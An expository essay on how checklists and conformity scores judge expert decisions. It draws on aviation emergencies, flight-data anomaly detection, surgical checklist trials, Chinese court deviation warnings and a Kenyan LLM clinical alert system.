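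The investigators therefore recommended a better checklist rather than leaving such emergencies to the captain's judgement. It would cover a double engine failure at low altitude and place the critical items early. They also endorsed "gates", conditions that send a crew to the right part of the list. Below 3,000 feet, for example, a gate might send the crew straight to step 27. Without one, pilots can get stuck in steps that do not fit their situation, as the first officer did with the restart. A checklist can also be too long for the emergency. When fire broke out on Swissair flight 111 in 1998, the crew's checklist would have taken 20 to 30 minutes to finish, and the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after they detected the problem.

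The NTSB also drew on a 2005 NASA review by Burian, Barshi and Dismukes of voluntary crew reports. Crews handled over 86% of emergencies well when a good checklist existed, and only about 7% when none did. The emergencies without a checklist were probably harder in other ways too, and pilots choose which events to report, so the gap overstates the effect of the checklist itself. Even so, trained pilots usually did not improvise well without a checklist.

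### Qantas 32: too many instructions

The crew of Qantas flight 32 had plenty of time but far more instructions than they could absorb. On November 4, 2010, an engine on their Airbus A380 burst four minutes after take-off from Singapore, with 469 people on board. Fragments went through the left wing and damaged about 650 wires. The aircraft's ECAM computer detects faults and displays the steps for dealing with each. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, said in an interview with Shorrock (2019), *QF32*, that forty checklists queued up in the first second and about sixty more over the next few minutes, whereas a pilot in a simulator might work through four.

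For about the first half minute, the crew ignored the messages and got the aircraft under control. They then asked for a holding pattern near the airport and worked through the lists. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigated the accident, reported that this took about 50 minutes. In a reply to a reader on his website, QF32 (2012), de Crespigny wrote that the crew's first rule was never to act on a single indication. Before carrying out a checklist, they looked for signs in related systems that the fault was real.

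The caution was justified, because with so many wires cut, ECAM often could not distinguish a missing signal from a reading of zero. It also treated each fault separately, so it did not work out how three growing fuel imbalances and the loss of most of the aircraft's roll control would together affect the landing. Some of the checklists would have made matters worse. When more fuel system messages arrived, the crew decided not to transfer any more fuel between tanks because they could not be sure that the system was intact. They did not catch everything. They shut down six of the eight hydraulic pumps, and de Crespigny learned four months later that most of the hydraulic and brake warnings had been false.

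Eventually he lost track of the failures and instead asked what still worked and whether it was enough to land. In Flight Safety Australia's *The lessons of history*, he described this as building a small Cessna out of the parts that were left. Before the approach, he also tested at a safe height how the aircraft handled as it slowed and extended its landing gear. By his account, this test was a habit from the air force and appeared in no Airbus or Qantas manual at the time. He considers running the test the most important decision of the flight. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, and nobody was hurt.

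The ATSB found that the crew had managed the event in accordance with standard operating procedures, although they had declined a step on the screen and added a check that was in no manual. The finding makes sense if the procedures include the captain's duty to judge whether a step is safe. A scoring system that held only the ECAM steps would have flagged the refusal to move fuel, so a designer has to encode the authority to depart from a checklist along with the checklist. De Crespigny also proposed changes to the cockpit, described on a later page of his site, QF32 (2015). One was to display the number of checklists still waiting, which Airbus has done on the A350.

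Both flights are well known because they ended well. They show that a good deviation from a checklist is possible, but not how often a captain makes things worse by reordering or refusing a step.

### What happens when crews skip steps on ordinary flights

Observations of routine flights provide better evidence on that. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit and records threats and errors. The crew takes part voluntarily, and the airline cannot use the data to punish anyone. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports the results of more than 20,000 such observations at over 70 airlines. On 49% of the flights, the crew deliberately departed from procedure at least once.

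| Deliberate departures on the flight | Average unintentional errors |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| One | 3.9 |
| Two or more | 7.5 |

The three groups faced about the same number of threats, such as bad weather or difficult instructions from controllers, so harder flights do not explain the pattern. The table does not prove that skipping a step causes other errors, though, because careless crews may do both more often. Observers also had to infer intent from what they saw and heard.

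What the crews skipped is the most useful detail for deciding which deviations to protect. Typical cases were reading a checklist from memory to save time and leaving out altitude calls. One captain told the first officer to ignore a controller's speed instruction and never told the controller. These departures had little to do with anything unusual about the flight, unlike the early start of the power unit on flight 1549. James Klinect, who ran the audits, estimated that about 20% of deliberate departures led to another error or an unsafe state of the aircraft. Most therefore did no visible harm, which helps explain why crews keep making them.

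The US Air Force's transport command used similar observations to find problems in its procedures. Cord and Powell (2024), in *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, analysed 700 flights from 2019 to 2023. Crews deliberately departed from procedure on 40% of flights and mismanaged such a departure on 10%. Many departures involved checklists, and the command's response included simplifying those checklists. As with overridden alerts, the rate alone is not enough to tell whether the crews or the steps are at fault.

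Landing approaches are a harder case. Airlines require an aircraft to be "stable" by a fixed height, often 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. In the audits this meant a speed no more than 5 knots below or 10 above target, a descent no faster than 1,000 feet a minute, and a position close to the correct path. If the approach isn't stable, the crew should climb away and try again (a go-around), but crews rarely do. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), a vice president of the foundation said that about 4% of approaches are unstable and about 3% of those lead to a go-around.

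The audit data had the same two percentages and also recorded how the landings went. Out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 would be unstable. Crews would go around in 12 of them, land uneventfully in 348, and land too long, too short or well off the centreline in the remaining 40. Crews that ignore the rule therefore land uneventfully about nine times in ten, and pilots come to believe from experience that continuing is fine. If every crew followed the rule, there would be 388 extra go-arounds to avoid 40 poor landings, and each go-around uses fuel and carries some risk.

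Whether that trade is good depends on how bad the 40 are. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority reported in an August 2026 notice, *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing*, that crews were continuing more unstable approaches than before. It estimated that such approaches are 80 to 100 times more likely to lead to an adverse event, most often a hard or deep landing or a tail strike. Some of that ratio probably reflects weak flying that would have caused trouble anyway. But weak flying is also a poor reason to continue, and in the audits 70% of unstable approaches had no link to weather or controllers and resulted from poor manual flying.

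The Civil Aviation Authority leaves the captain the authority to land from an unstable approach, but says the captain should be able to point to a specific hazard, such as a fault in the aircraft, that makes going around the greater risk. Neither a late schedule nor a lack of confidence in flying a go-around counts. The rule is fixed, with an exception narrow enough for a reviewer to check afterwards. Some airlines in the audits had unstable approaches on fewer than 1% of flights. These airlines typically required stability by 1,500 feet and talked to pilots after unstable approaches to learn what had happened. Many airlines also scan flight recordings for unstable approaches.

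### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought the idea into operating theatres with a one-page list of 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. Staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, ask about allergies, and count sponges and needles. The list does not tell the surgeon how to operate. One item asks whether the patient has received antibiotics within the last hour, with "yes" and "not applicable" as the possible answers, so the team must ask the question but can still decide whether to give the drug.

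*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Gawande and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist's introduction with 3,955 after it, at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and serious complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes over the same months could have contributed, as could the teams' knowledge that researchers were watching. The share of patients who received all of six basic safety measures rose from 34% to 57%, perhaps too small a gain to explain the fall in deaths by itself. Haynes and colleagues thought that better teamwork might account for part of the effect.

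Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but chance could explain both changes. The estimate for deaths was compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise. This range allows for a modest benefit but excludes a halving of deaths like the one in the eight hospitals.

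| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| **How the list arrived** | Local teams introduced it with training and support | Hospitals adopted it under public reporting |
| **Deaths** | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| **Complications** | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Lucian Leape, a surgeon and pioneer of patient safety, argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014) that the Ontario hospitals had probably not really used the list. They reported compliance above 90%, but staff can complete a form without having the conversation it records. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, watched 142 children's operations at a hospital that recorded full compliance. None of the teams carried out every item before the incision, and on average they completed four of thirteen. Three months may also be too short for a team to change its habits.

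A sceptic can answer that this defence is hard to refute, since any failure can be blamed on poor use. The sceptic attributes the 2009 gains to training and attention, or to trends already under way. A Norwegian trial by Haugen and colleagues (2015) addresses part of this objection because it introduced the list to surgical specialties in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the fall in deaths could have been due to chance. The trial supports Leape's side, though the teams also received training, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the list and how much from the effort to introduce it.

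Both sides agree that the Ontario paperwork showed high compliance, so a conformity score built from ticked boxes would have been close to perfect even though patients had no measurable gain. Anyone buying a system to score fixed steps needs one that checks for evidence of each step, such as the position of an aircraft's flaps or the time a nurse gave a drug.

### Which steps to fix

A step is a good candidate for fixing when omitting it is a known cause of harm, when it hardly depends on the case, when someone can verify it quickly, and when doing it needlessly costs little. The four criteria fit together in one inequality. Suppose experts would wrongly omit the step in a share *s* of cases if nobody checked, and each omission does harm *h*. Checking costs *c* every time. In a share *w* of cases the step is wrong for the case, and carrying it out there does harm *m*. If fixing the step prevents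 all the omissions but also forces the step on the cases it does not fit, it is worthwhile when

*sh* > *c* + *wm*

A known cause of harm makes *h* large, and a quick check keeps *c* small. *w* is near zero when the step depends little on the case, and *m* is small when the step does little harm if done needlessly. One criterion can make up for another. For example, if a step is never wrong, it does not matter how much harm it would do in the wrong case.

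In a hypothetical example, staff forget to give a pre-surgery drug to 5 patients in 100, and each omission causes 10 units of harm. Another 4 in 100 should not have the drug and would each suffer 20 units of harm if they got it. A check adds a burden equal to 0.05 units per patient. Requiring the drug for everyone prevents an average of 0.5 units of harm per patient but adds 0.85 (0.05 from the check and 0.8 from giving the drug to patients who should not have it), so it does more harm than good. The WHO checklist fixes only the question, so staff must confirm either that the patient has had the drug or that the patient should not have it. If they answer correctly, no patient is wrongly given the drug, and the check prevents 0.5 units while adding 0.05.

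Applied to steps from aviation and medicine, the criteria sort them roughly as follows.

| Step | Where it passes or fails | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Release the control lock before take-off | Passes all four | Fix it |
| Confirm the patient and the site of the operation | Passes all four | Fix it |
| Go around from an unstable approach | Costs fuel and carries some risk | Fix it, with an exception for a specific hazard |
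| Try to restart both engines | Depends on altitude and damage, and takes time | Put it behind a gate |
| Prescribe an anticoagulant for atrial fibrillation | Depends on the patient's risk of bleeding | Fix the question and leave the answer open |

The same step can move between rows as conditions change. Restarting the engines belongs near the top of a list for a failure at 30,000 feet, but at 2,800 feet it took up time the crew could not spare. Airbus's assumption of high altitude was reasonable for most flights, but the checklist had no altitude check that would send a low-flying crew past the restart. Whoever writes a list should therefore record the conditions that each fixed step assumes, so that a crew or software can tell when they no longer hold.

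The number of fixed steps also needs a limit, because each extra item takes attention from the ones that prevent deaths. A hospital or airline can review how often each item has caught a real omission and how serious that omission was. An item that has caught nothing may still belong on the list if the harm from missing it would be catastrophic, as with the control lock. Dropping an item that has caught nothing and guards against only minor harm leaves more time for the rest.

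## Building the norm and the score

Software can check directly whether a control lock is off, but for most of an expert's decisions, nobody has written down a single right answer. The builder of a scoring system therefore has to construct a norm from guidelines or past cases. This means choosing which cases to compare with, how to allow for difficult ones, how to measure distance from the norm, and how large a distance triggers a flag. Flight monitoring is a good model because aircraft record hundreds of measurements and experienced pilots have reviewed the resulting flags. The monitoring happens after landing, so this evidence applies to audit, not advice or enforcement.

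### Fixed limits

Airlines have monitored routine flight recordings since the 1970s. They usually look for exceedances, which are recorded values that cross a preset limit. *Anomaly Detection in Airline Routine Operations Using Flight Data Recorder Data* (Li, 2013), an MIT doctoral thesis, gives some typical definitions. One flags an approach if the aircraft is below 1,000 feet and exceeds its reference landing speed by more than a number of knots that each airline chooses.

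A fixed limit is easy to explain, and a pilot who disagrees with it knows what to argue against. But a limit that is too loose is harder to notice than one that is too tight. Oehling and Barry point out in *Using machine learning methods in airline flight data monitoring* that a limit set too tight produces pointless flags until somebody corrects it. A limit set too loose produces none, and people rarely review flights without flags. A list of limits also covers only the events that somebody thought of. NASA researchers Oza and Stephens add in *Data-Driven Safety* (2021) that a limit may have been right when the airline set it but wrong for the way the airline flies now.

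### Choosing the reference cases

NASA's alternative was the Morning Report, software that compared new flights with earlier ones overnight and gave analysts a list of the unusual ones in the morning. It computed an atypicality score, a measure of how far a case lies from most past cases, so nobody had to set a limit for each measurement.

Whether a flight counts as unusual then depends on the flights it is compared with. *Comparative Analyses of Operational Flights with AirFASE and The Morning Report Tools* (Maille and Statler, 2009) describes a test of the software on 289 easyJet flights, all in the same type of Airbus and between the same two cities. The first 210 served as the reference, and the researchers scored the other 79. By the airline's fixed limits, one of the 79 had descended dangerously fast on approach. The Morning Report gave that approach a score of zero, probably because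 172 of the 289 flights had descended fast enough to break at least the mildest of the airline's limits, so a fast descent was normal on that route.

A learned norm can turn a bad habit into the standard if enough people share it. Li states the necessary assumption that most flights are safe, so an uncommon pattern may indicate more risk. That is reasonable for airlines, where accidents are very rare, but it would have been a poor assumption for tonsil removal in Stowe.

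Another problem with a norm that software relearns from recent cases is that it changes along with the practice it measures. AeroSafety World's *Normal Distributions, Outlier Risk* proposes comparing recent landings with a benchmark that reflects the written procedure. In its simulated example, the average touchdown point shifts from 1,500 feet past the start of the runway to 1,250 feet. The fixed benchmark reveals the shift, but a norm relearned every month from the latest landings might not, since each month would look much like the one before.

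### Allowing for the difficulty of the case

A heavy aircraft has to approach faster than a light one, so the same speed can be correct for one flight and dangerous for another. The usual remedy is to compare each case with what is normal for cases of its kind:

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Here *x* is the recorded value, *m* is the average for similar cases, and *s* is the standard deviation for those cases, which measures how widely their values spread. A *z* of 2 means the value is two standard deviations above the average.

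Suppose half of an airline's flights are heavy and approach at an average of 140 knots, and the other half are light and approach at an average of 120, with a standard deviation of 5 knots in each group. A light aircraft that approaches at 140 knots is four standard deviations above the average for light flights. If the airline pools all its flights, the average becomes 130 and the standard deviation about 11, so the same approach is less than one standard deviation above the average.

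Similarly, in the easyJet test, eight of the 79 flights had seriously fast approaches by the airline's fixed limits, which allowed for weight. The Morning Report used plain airspeed and rated only one of the eight as highly atypical.

*Example Application of The Aviation Performance Measuring System (APMS)* (Chidester, 2004) describes a larger trial of the same software on 16,493 flights. The trial compared each flight only with others of the same airline, aircraft type, airport and phase of flight. It left out airports with fewer than 100 departures and arrivals, because a narrow comparison needs enough cases. A hospital would face the same shortage of cases with patients who have several illnesses at once, the group that most guidelines fit worst.

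The builder also has to decide what not to adjust for. Chidester found that unstable approaches almost always began as "high-energy" arrivals, with the aircraft too high or too fast well before the final approach. If software compared such an approach only with others that began the same way, the approach would look normal. A sensible rule is to adjust for what the expert was given, such as the aircraft's weight or the patient's age, but not for what the expert did earlier in the same case. This rule can be hard to apply. Chidester suspected that crowded airspace caused some high-energy arrivals, in which case the problem lay with the route, not the crew.

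No adjustment can use information the software lacks. The Morning Report had no weather measurements, so a crew that flew around a storm would have an unusual path with no recorded reason. This is the same problem as the eye bleed with no code.

### Measuring the distance

Once each measurement is on a common scale, the simplest distance from the norm combines them as follows:

*d* = √(*z*₁² + *z*₂² + … + *z*ₙ²)

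In an invented example, software measures three things about each approach and expresses each in standard deviations from normal.

| | Speed | Height | Distance from centreline | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flight A** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| **Flight B** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

If the airline sets a limit of three standard deviations on each measurement, it flags only flight B. The combined distance ranks flight A as more unusual because its several moderate deviations add up.

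Oehling and Barry found two real approaches like flight A. Both had triggered only medium-severity exceedances, such as extending the flaps and landing gear late, so the airline's pilots had not reviewed them. The combined score put both near the top of the list. Pilots then reviewed the two flights and gave them the second-highest severity rating of any approach in the study.

The simple formula counts the same problem several times when measurements move together, as thrust and fuel flow do. Li notes that if most of the recorded values concern the engines, engine problems will dominate the results. Both Li and the NASA team therefore used principal component analysis, which replaces overlapping measurements with a smaller number of uncorrelated ones.

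The formula also assumes that there is a single normal way to do the task. If half the flights to an airport arrive from the north and half from the south, the average path is one that nobody flies, and a lost aircraft on that path would have a distance of zero. Li's solution was to look for clusters, meaning groups of similar flights:

1. Line up all flights at a shared event, such as the moment the crew applies take-off power, and take every measurement at the same intervals from there. In a test on 365 Boeing 777 flights, Li took 68 measurements at 91 moments, which gave 6,188 numbers for each take-off. These numbers place the flight as a point in a space with 6,188 dimensions.
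2. Use principal component analysis to reduce the dimensions while keeping 90% of the variation. In the test, this left 77.
3. Choose a radius and a minimum number of flights, in this case five. Wherever at least that many flights lie within the radius, they form a cluster, which grows by taking in neighbours that pass the same test.
4. Treat any flight that ends up outside every cluster as an outlier.

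With clusters, a flight can be normal in several ways. The Morning Report also used clusters, and its score combined a flight's distance from the centre of all flights with how rare its cluster was.

### Setting the cut-off

In Li's method, a smaller radius leaves more flights outside the clusters. Li set the radius to produce roughly a target share of outliers. For the 365 approaches, targets of 1%, 3% and 5% produced 3, 10 and 16 outliers. The number of flagged flights therefore depended on how many the analysts wanted to review, not on how many had gone wrong.

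NASA's documents give different cut-offs for the Morning Report. Chidester describes a list of the most extreme 5% of flights, while NASA Tech Briefs (2006) describes a list of the top 20%. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would have 50 to review under the first cut-off and 200 under the second. Even if every crew flew perfectly, their flights would still vary, and the most extreme 5% would be listed.

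Oehling and Barry give the best figure for how many atypical flights matter for safety. They scored about 1.1 million approaches at a large airline, using 60 measurements for each. Their method compares how densely other flights cluster around a flight in the data with how densely they cluster around its neighbours, and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. They flagged the 134 approaches that scored 0.99 or more, and the airline's review pilots judged 22 of these, or 16%, to matter for safety.

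A single recording fault had caused 27 of the false alarms, and without them the share would have been 21%. That is close to the 23% for the airline's fixed limits, which it had been refining for 15 years. The fixed limits had missed 17 of the 22 relevant flights, but they had found 1,982 relevant events over the same three years, so the new method could only supplement them.

Reviewers do not always agree on which deviations matter. Li asked four airline pilots to judge 16 flights, chosen to represent the patterns among 88 that software had flagged. All four considered two rushed approaches hazardous, but they split evenly on several other flights. Their agreement on whether flights were abnormal ranged from 0.04 to 0.38, depending on which version of the software had flagged the flights. On this scale, 0 is no agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement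 may have arisen because each pilot saw a given flight in a different display format. One reviewer praised the unusual thrust pattern in a flagged flight as a very good technique for saving fuel and reducing noise.

Some flights are atypical because the crew did what it should. Chidester's list included crews who had correctly followed a collision warning and others who had used an approved reduced-power take-off that saves money. In the easyJet test, one of the most atypical take-offs probably occurred because the crew responded well to a sudden wind change. The software also found a possible fault in an aircraft's fuel control that no fixed limit had caught. A high atypicality score is therefore a good reason to review a case without assuming that anyone is to blame.

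Narrowing the definition of "unusual" reduces false alarms but misses more real problems. Oza and Stephens describe software their team was developing instead, which selects only the most informative cases for experts to label, then learns from their labels to separate hazards from harmless anomalies. The score then depends on what experts think is dangerous as well as on what is rare.

### Errors that conform to the norm

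Flight monitoring finds unusual flights, but bad decisions can also be entirely usual. Suppose experts make 10,000 decisions, and a review of every case gives these results:

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conforms to the norm** | 8,550 | 450 | 9,000 |
| **Deviates from the norm** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | 9,150 | 850 | 10,000 |

The 450 bad decisions in the first row are cases that the norm did not fit, such as a patient with an uncoded eye bleed who received an anticoagulant. If the system flags every deviation, 40% of its flags are correct, and it misses 450 of the 850 bad decisions.

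A higher cut-off might make the flags more accurate, but changing the cut-off cannot fix this, because a decision that matches the norm has a distance of zero and never gets a flag. Enforcing the norm would remove the good deviations along with the bad ones. If each case has exactly one right action, it would also raise the number of bad decisions from 850 to 1,050.

Reviewers can find conforming errors only by looking at conforming cases. In this example, a random sample of 200 would contain about ten bad decisions, enough for a rough estimate. Sampling does not work where errors are very rare. Oehling and Barry put safety-relevant events at about one flight in a thousand, even on a very pessimistic assumption about how many go undetected, so a sample of 200 flights would probably contain none.

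### Norms that copy a place or a period

Alami, Lehoux and colleagues (2020) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Health Technology Assessment* that clinicians in some countries stopped using IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, because it reflected American practice. A recommendation that is right in the United States can be wrong in a country where the drug is unavailable or patients' insurance does not cover it. If a hospital there had used Watson to score its doctors, it would have counted sensible adaptations as deviations.

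Copying can also go unnoticed. Alami and colleagues describe an imaging system that was trained on data from two American hospitals and did badly at a third. It had relied on image features that came from the first two hospitals' scanners and were invisible to people. Even a large set of training data can come from too few places.

Tight glucose control in intensive care shows how a norm can copy accepted practice that later turns out to be harmful. In 2001 Van den Berghe and colleagues reported that using insulin to keep blood sugar between 80 and 110 mg/dL cut deaths in a Belgian surgical intensive care unit from 8.0% to 4.6%. Professional bodies recommended tight control, and many hospitals adopted it. In 2009 a much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, compared a similar target with a looser one of 180 or less in about 6,100 patients. After 90 days, 27.5% of the patients under tight control had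 died, against 24.9% of the others, or about one extra death for every 38 patients treated with tight control. Dangerously low blood sugar occurred in 6.8% of patients under tight control and 0.5% of the others.

A conformity score built by a hospital in 2005 would probably have flagged a doctor who let a patient's blood sugar settle at 160 mg/dL. Later trial evidence suggests that doctor's patients were safer. How quickly a hospital can correct such a norm depends on where the norm came from. The hospital can replace a written rule as soon as the evidence changes. But a model trained on records from 2002 to 2008 would keep treating tight control as normal, and flagging the doctors who were quickest to act on the new trial, until somebody retrained it.

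### Testing a system against its own norm

*Assessing the decision quality of artificial intelligence and oncologists of different experience* (Han, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared an AI system with 27 Chinese physicians on 531 cases of early breast cancer. Each case required decisions about chemotherapy, radiotherapy, hormone therapy and targeted drugs. The physicians entered their decisions in an online questionnaire and could revise them after seeing the system's advice, so the study concerns advice rather than enforcement. The system's recommendations matched the guideline 97.5% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the physicians.

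The comparison is partly circular. The Chinese Society of Clinical Oncology publishes the guideline, and developers built the AI on the society's platform, using its guidelines along with patient data and expert experience. A panel of three specialists, two of whom had helped write the guideline, decided what it recommended for each case. The 97.5% result shows that the system applies the guideline accurately, but not that the guideline was right for these patients, because any error in the guideline would be in both the system and the answer key.

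A physician who rightly departs from the guideline for some patients also scores lower than a system that always follows it. Han and colleagues recognise part of the problem, noting that high conformity need not mean great skill, because junior physicians tend to stick to guidelines until they have more experience. They also cite a study in which Watson for Oncology agreed with junior physicians 68% of the time and with senior ones 54%. The senior physicians could have been out of date, or they could have seen things Watson missed, and the rate of agreement cannot show which.

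Agreement with a guideline is still worth testing. Such a test would have exposed the Dutch software's failure to detect that patients were taking warfarin, and agreement matters in places where physicians rarely see a specialist. But a claim that a system decides better than physicians needs other evidence, such as patients' outcomes or judgments by independent experts who do not know which decisions came from the software. The same holds for language models that judge doctors' notes against a guideline.

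### Warnings for unusual judgments in Chinese courts

Chinese courts have applied a similar method to judges. Software selects past judgments it treats as similar from a database and triggers a warning if a draft judgment differs too much from them. Papagianneas, in *Towards Smarter and Fairer Justice?*, a review of Chinese scholarship, identifies consistency and supervision among the ideas that guide the debate. Consistency is a benefit if people who did the same thing now get very different sentences. Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021) are more worried, cautioning in *Automating Fairness?* that enthusiasm for algorithmic governance and attacks on judicial authority could be intertwined.

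The evidence that courts use such warnings has grown, but it is still thin. The Diplomat (2019) reported only that some courts had tried to develop an "abnormal judgment warning", alongside a tool that sends judges similar cases. Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, uses fieldwork and court documents to describe warnings that are in use. Judges have to search for similar cases before they rule. Alerts appear when a draft departs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and some platforms propose a correction. Judges must justify a deviation to the court's leadership before they can proceed. One provincial high court described the change as going "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

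If Luo's description is accurate, this is the example in this section closest to enforcement. But Luo gives no figures for how many courts use the alerts, how often they appear, or how often a judge changes a draft because of one. The account also does not show whether the changed judgments were better or only more alike.

Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reports that China's top judge said AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges bear responsibility. It lists the main uses as file review, transcripts, case retrieval and drafting. This is consistent with Luo, because a judge can have final legal authority and still find it easier to change a draft than to defend it to a superior.

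The method depends heavily on what counts as a similar case, which Luo says internal court authorities often decide. Suppose the software matches thefts by the amount stolen and the thief's criminal record. A lighter sentence for somebody who repaid the victim would then look abnormal, even if the law lets judges take repayment into account. The judge would have to explain a sentence that looks abnormal only because the software ignored the repayment.

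### Questions to ask before buying a norm

A buyer can put most of these problems to the seller as questions, whether the norm is a written rule or a learned one.

1. Which guideline or whose past decisions does the norm come from, and from what places and years? Watson's users abroad needed this answer before they bought it.
2. Does anyone know whether the reference cases turned out well? If not, the score measures only how common a decision is.
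3. Did experts make the reference decisions before the system began to influence them? Otherwise the norm partly reflects the system's own earlier advice.
4. What good reasons for deviating are missing from the data? Practitioners can usually list several, and the buyer can check whether the software has a field for each.
5. Which differences between cases does the score adjust for, and did the expert control any of them?
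6. How many comparable cases lie behind each score, and does the system give no score when there are too few?
7. Who chose the cut-off, and did they base it on likely harm or on how many flags the reviewers had time to read?
8. What share of flags did independent reviewers judge important, and how often did they agree with each other? The seller should also have checked a sample of cases without flags, since that is the only way to find errors that conform to the norm.
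9. What did the seller test the system against? If the answer is the guideline that the developers built it from, the buyer still needs evidence about outcomes.
10. Who changes the norm when new evidence appears, and how long does it take? After a reversal like the one on glucose control, the buyer also needs a way to correct scores that experts received under the old norm.

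## Setting the threshold and the form of the alert

Designers of software that detects deviations must also decide whether to tell the expert, when to do so, and how hard the flag should be to ignore. People learn to click past flags that appear too often, but a flag they can't click past will sometimes block a good decision. AI Consult, the Kenyan system that reads clinicians' notes, is a useful case because its developers described their choices in detail and two large studies tested it. Clinicians always made the final decision, so the evidence is about advisory flags rather than ones that block a decision, although in one of the studies managers also tracked who acted on the advice.

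### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. In 2024 Penda gave its clinicians a button that asked a language model for comments on a patient's record. Clinicians pressed it in 47% of consultations between July and September that year (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*).

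*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version, introduced in January 2025, which runs without the clinician pressing a button. The record system sends the note to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes one of five parts and moves on: the main complaint and vital signs, the history and examination, the tests ordered, the diagnosis, and the treatment. Penda's prompt adds Kenyan guidelines, local conditions and sample answers. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

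| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | No concerns | Nothing; a tick appears |
| **Yellow** | Moderate concerns | Nothing; a bell appears, which the clinician may click |
| **Red** | A safety-critical problem | Read and acknowledge a pop-up, then change the decision or keep it |

In one case, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a toddler with diarrhoea, although a stool test had found no parasites. The alert turned red, and the clinician removed the drug.

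Penda first considered checking the note when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. If the check runs earlier, the model comments on unfinished work. In testing, acknowledging a red alert about one part of the note triggered a check of the half-written next part, which could produce another red alert, so engineers had to remove that trigger.

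### Why Penda made red alerts rarer

Penda sets the threshold in the prompt, which describes what should count as red and gives examples. In early tests, red alerts appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but acting on every alert would have required clinicians to change their note-taking too drastically, so Penda chose a more lenient threshold.

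The revised prompt reserves red for omissions that prevent a proper diagnosis, such as a missing abdominal examination when the patient may have appendicitis, and rules it out for side issues, such as the sexual history of a patient with a mild sore throat. Missing vital signs still trigger red alerts because clinicians need these readings to choose tests and make a diagnosis. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes another false trigger, in which the software flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, although Penda does not routinely take them.

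Penda therefore moved the norm towards existing practice because clinicians could absorb only so many alerts, not because new evidence showed that the missing history was harmless. That can still be the right choice. Suppose 20 of 100 visits include a serious omission. A strict definition of red produces 10 alerts, of which 8 are correct, and clinicians act on three quarters of those, so they fix 6 omissions. A looser definition produces 50 alerts, of which 16 are correct. If clinicians have grown tired of the false alerts and act on only a quarter of the correct ones, they fix 4 omissions, even though the looser definition detects twice as many.

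The designer cannot know in advance how quickly clinicians will tire of alerts, but can count the alerts beforehand. Penda ran the software in "shadow mode" for some clinicians, logging the model's colours without displaying them. A hospital could do the same to compare several thresholds before anyone sees an alert.

### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians access to the tool. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which visits involved it. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. The raters were strict, since these figures imply that they found treatment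 errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

The tool had achieved much less in February, when treatment errors were only 4% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians who could see the red alerts left almost as many unresolved as those who could not. Penda then began active coaching. Managers also sent each clinician a personal "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, and showed how the clinician ranked among colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The study therefore tested an alert combined with a conformity score and some social pressure.

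Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check of any part came back red fell from 45% to 35%. Among the others, it stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians with the tool may have learned to avoid mistakes, or to write notes that satisfied the software. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

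### The randomized trial of patients' health

The second study, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, measured whether patients fared better. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Unlike in the 2025 study, the clinical officers received no extra incentives to follow the alerts.

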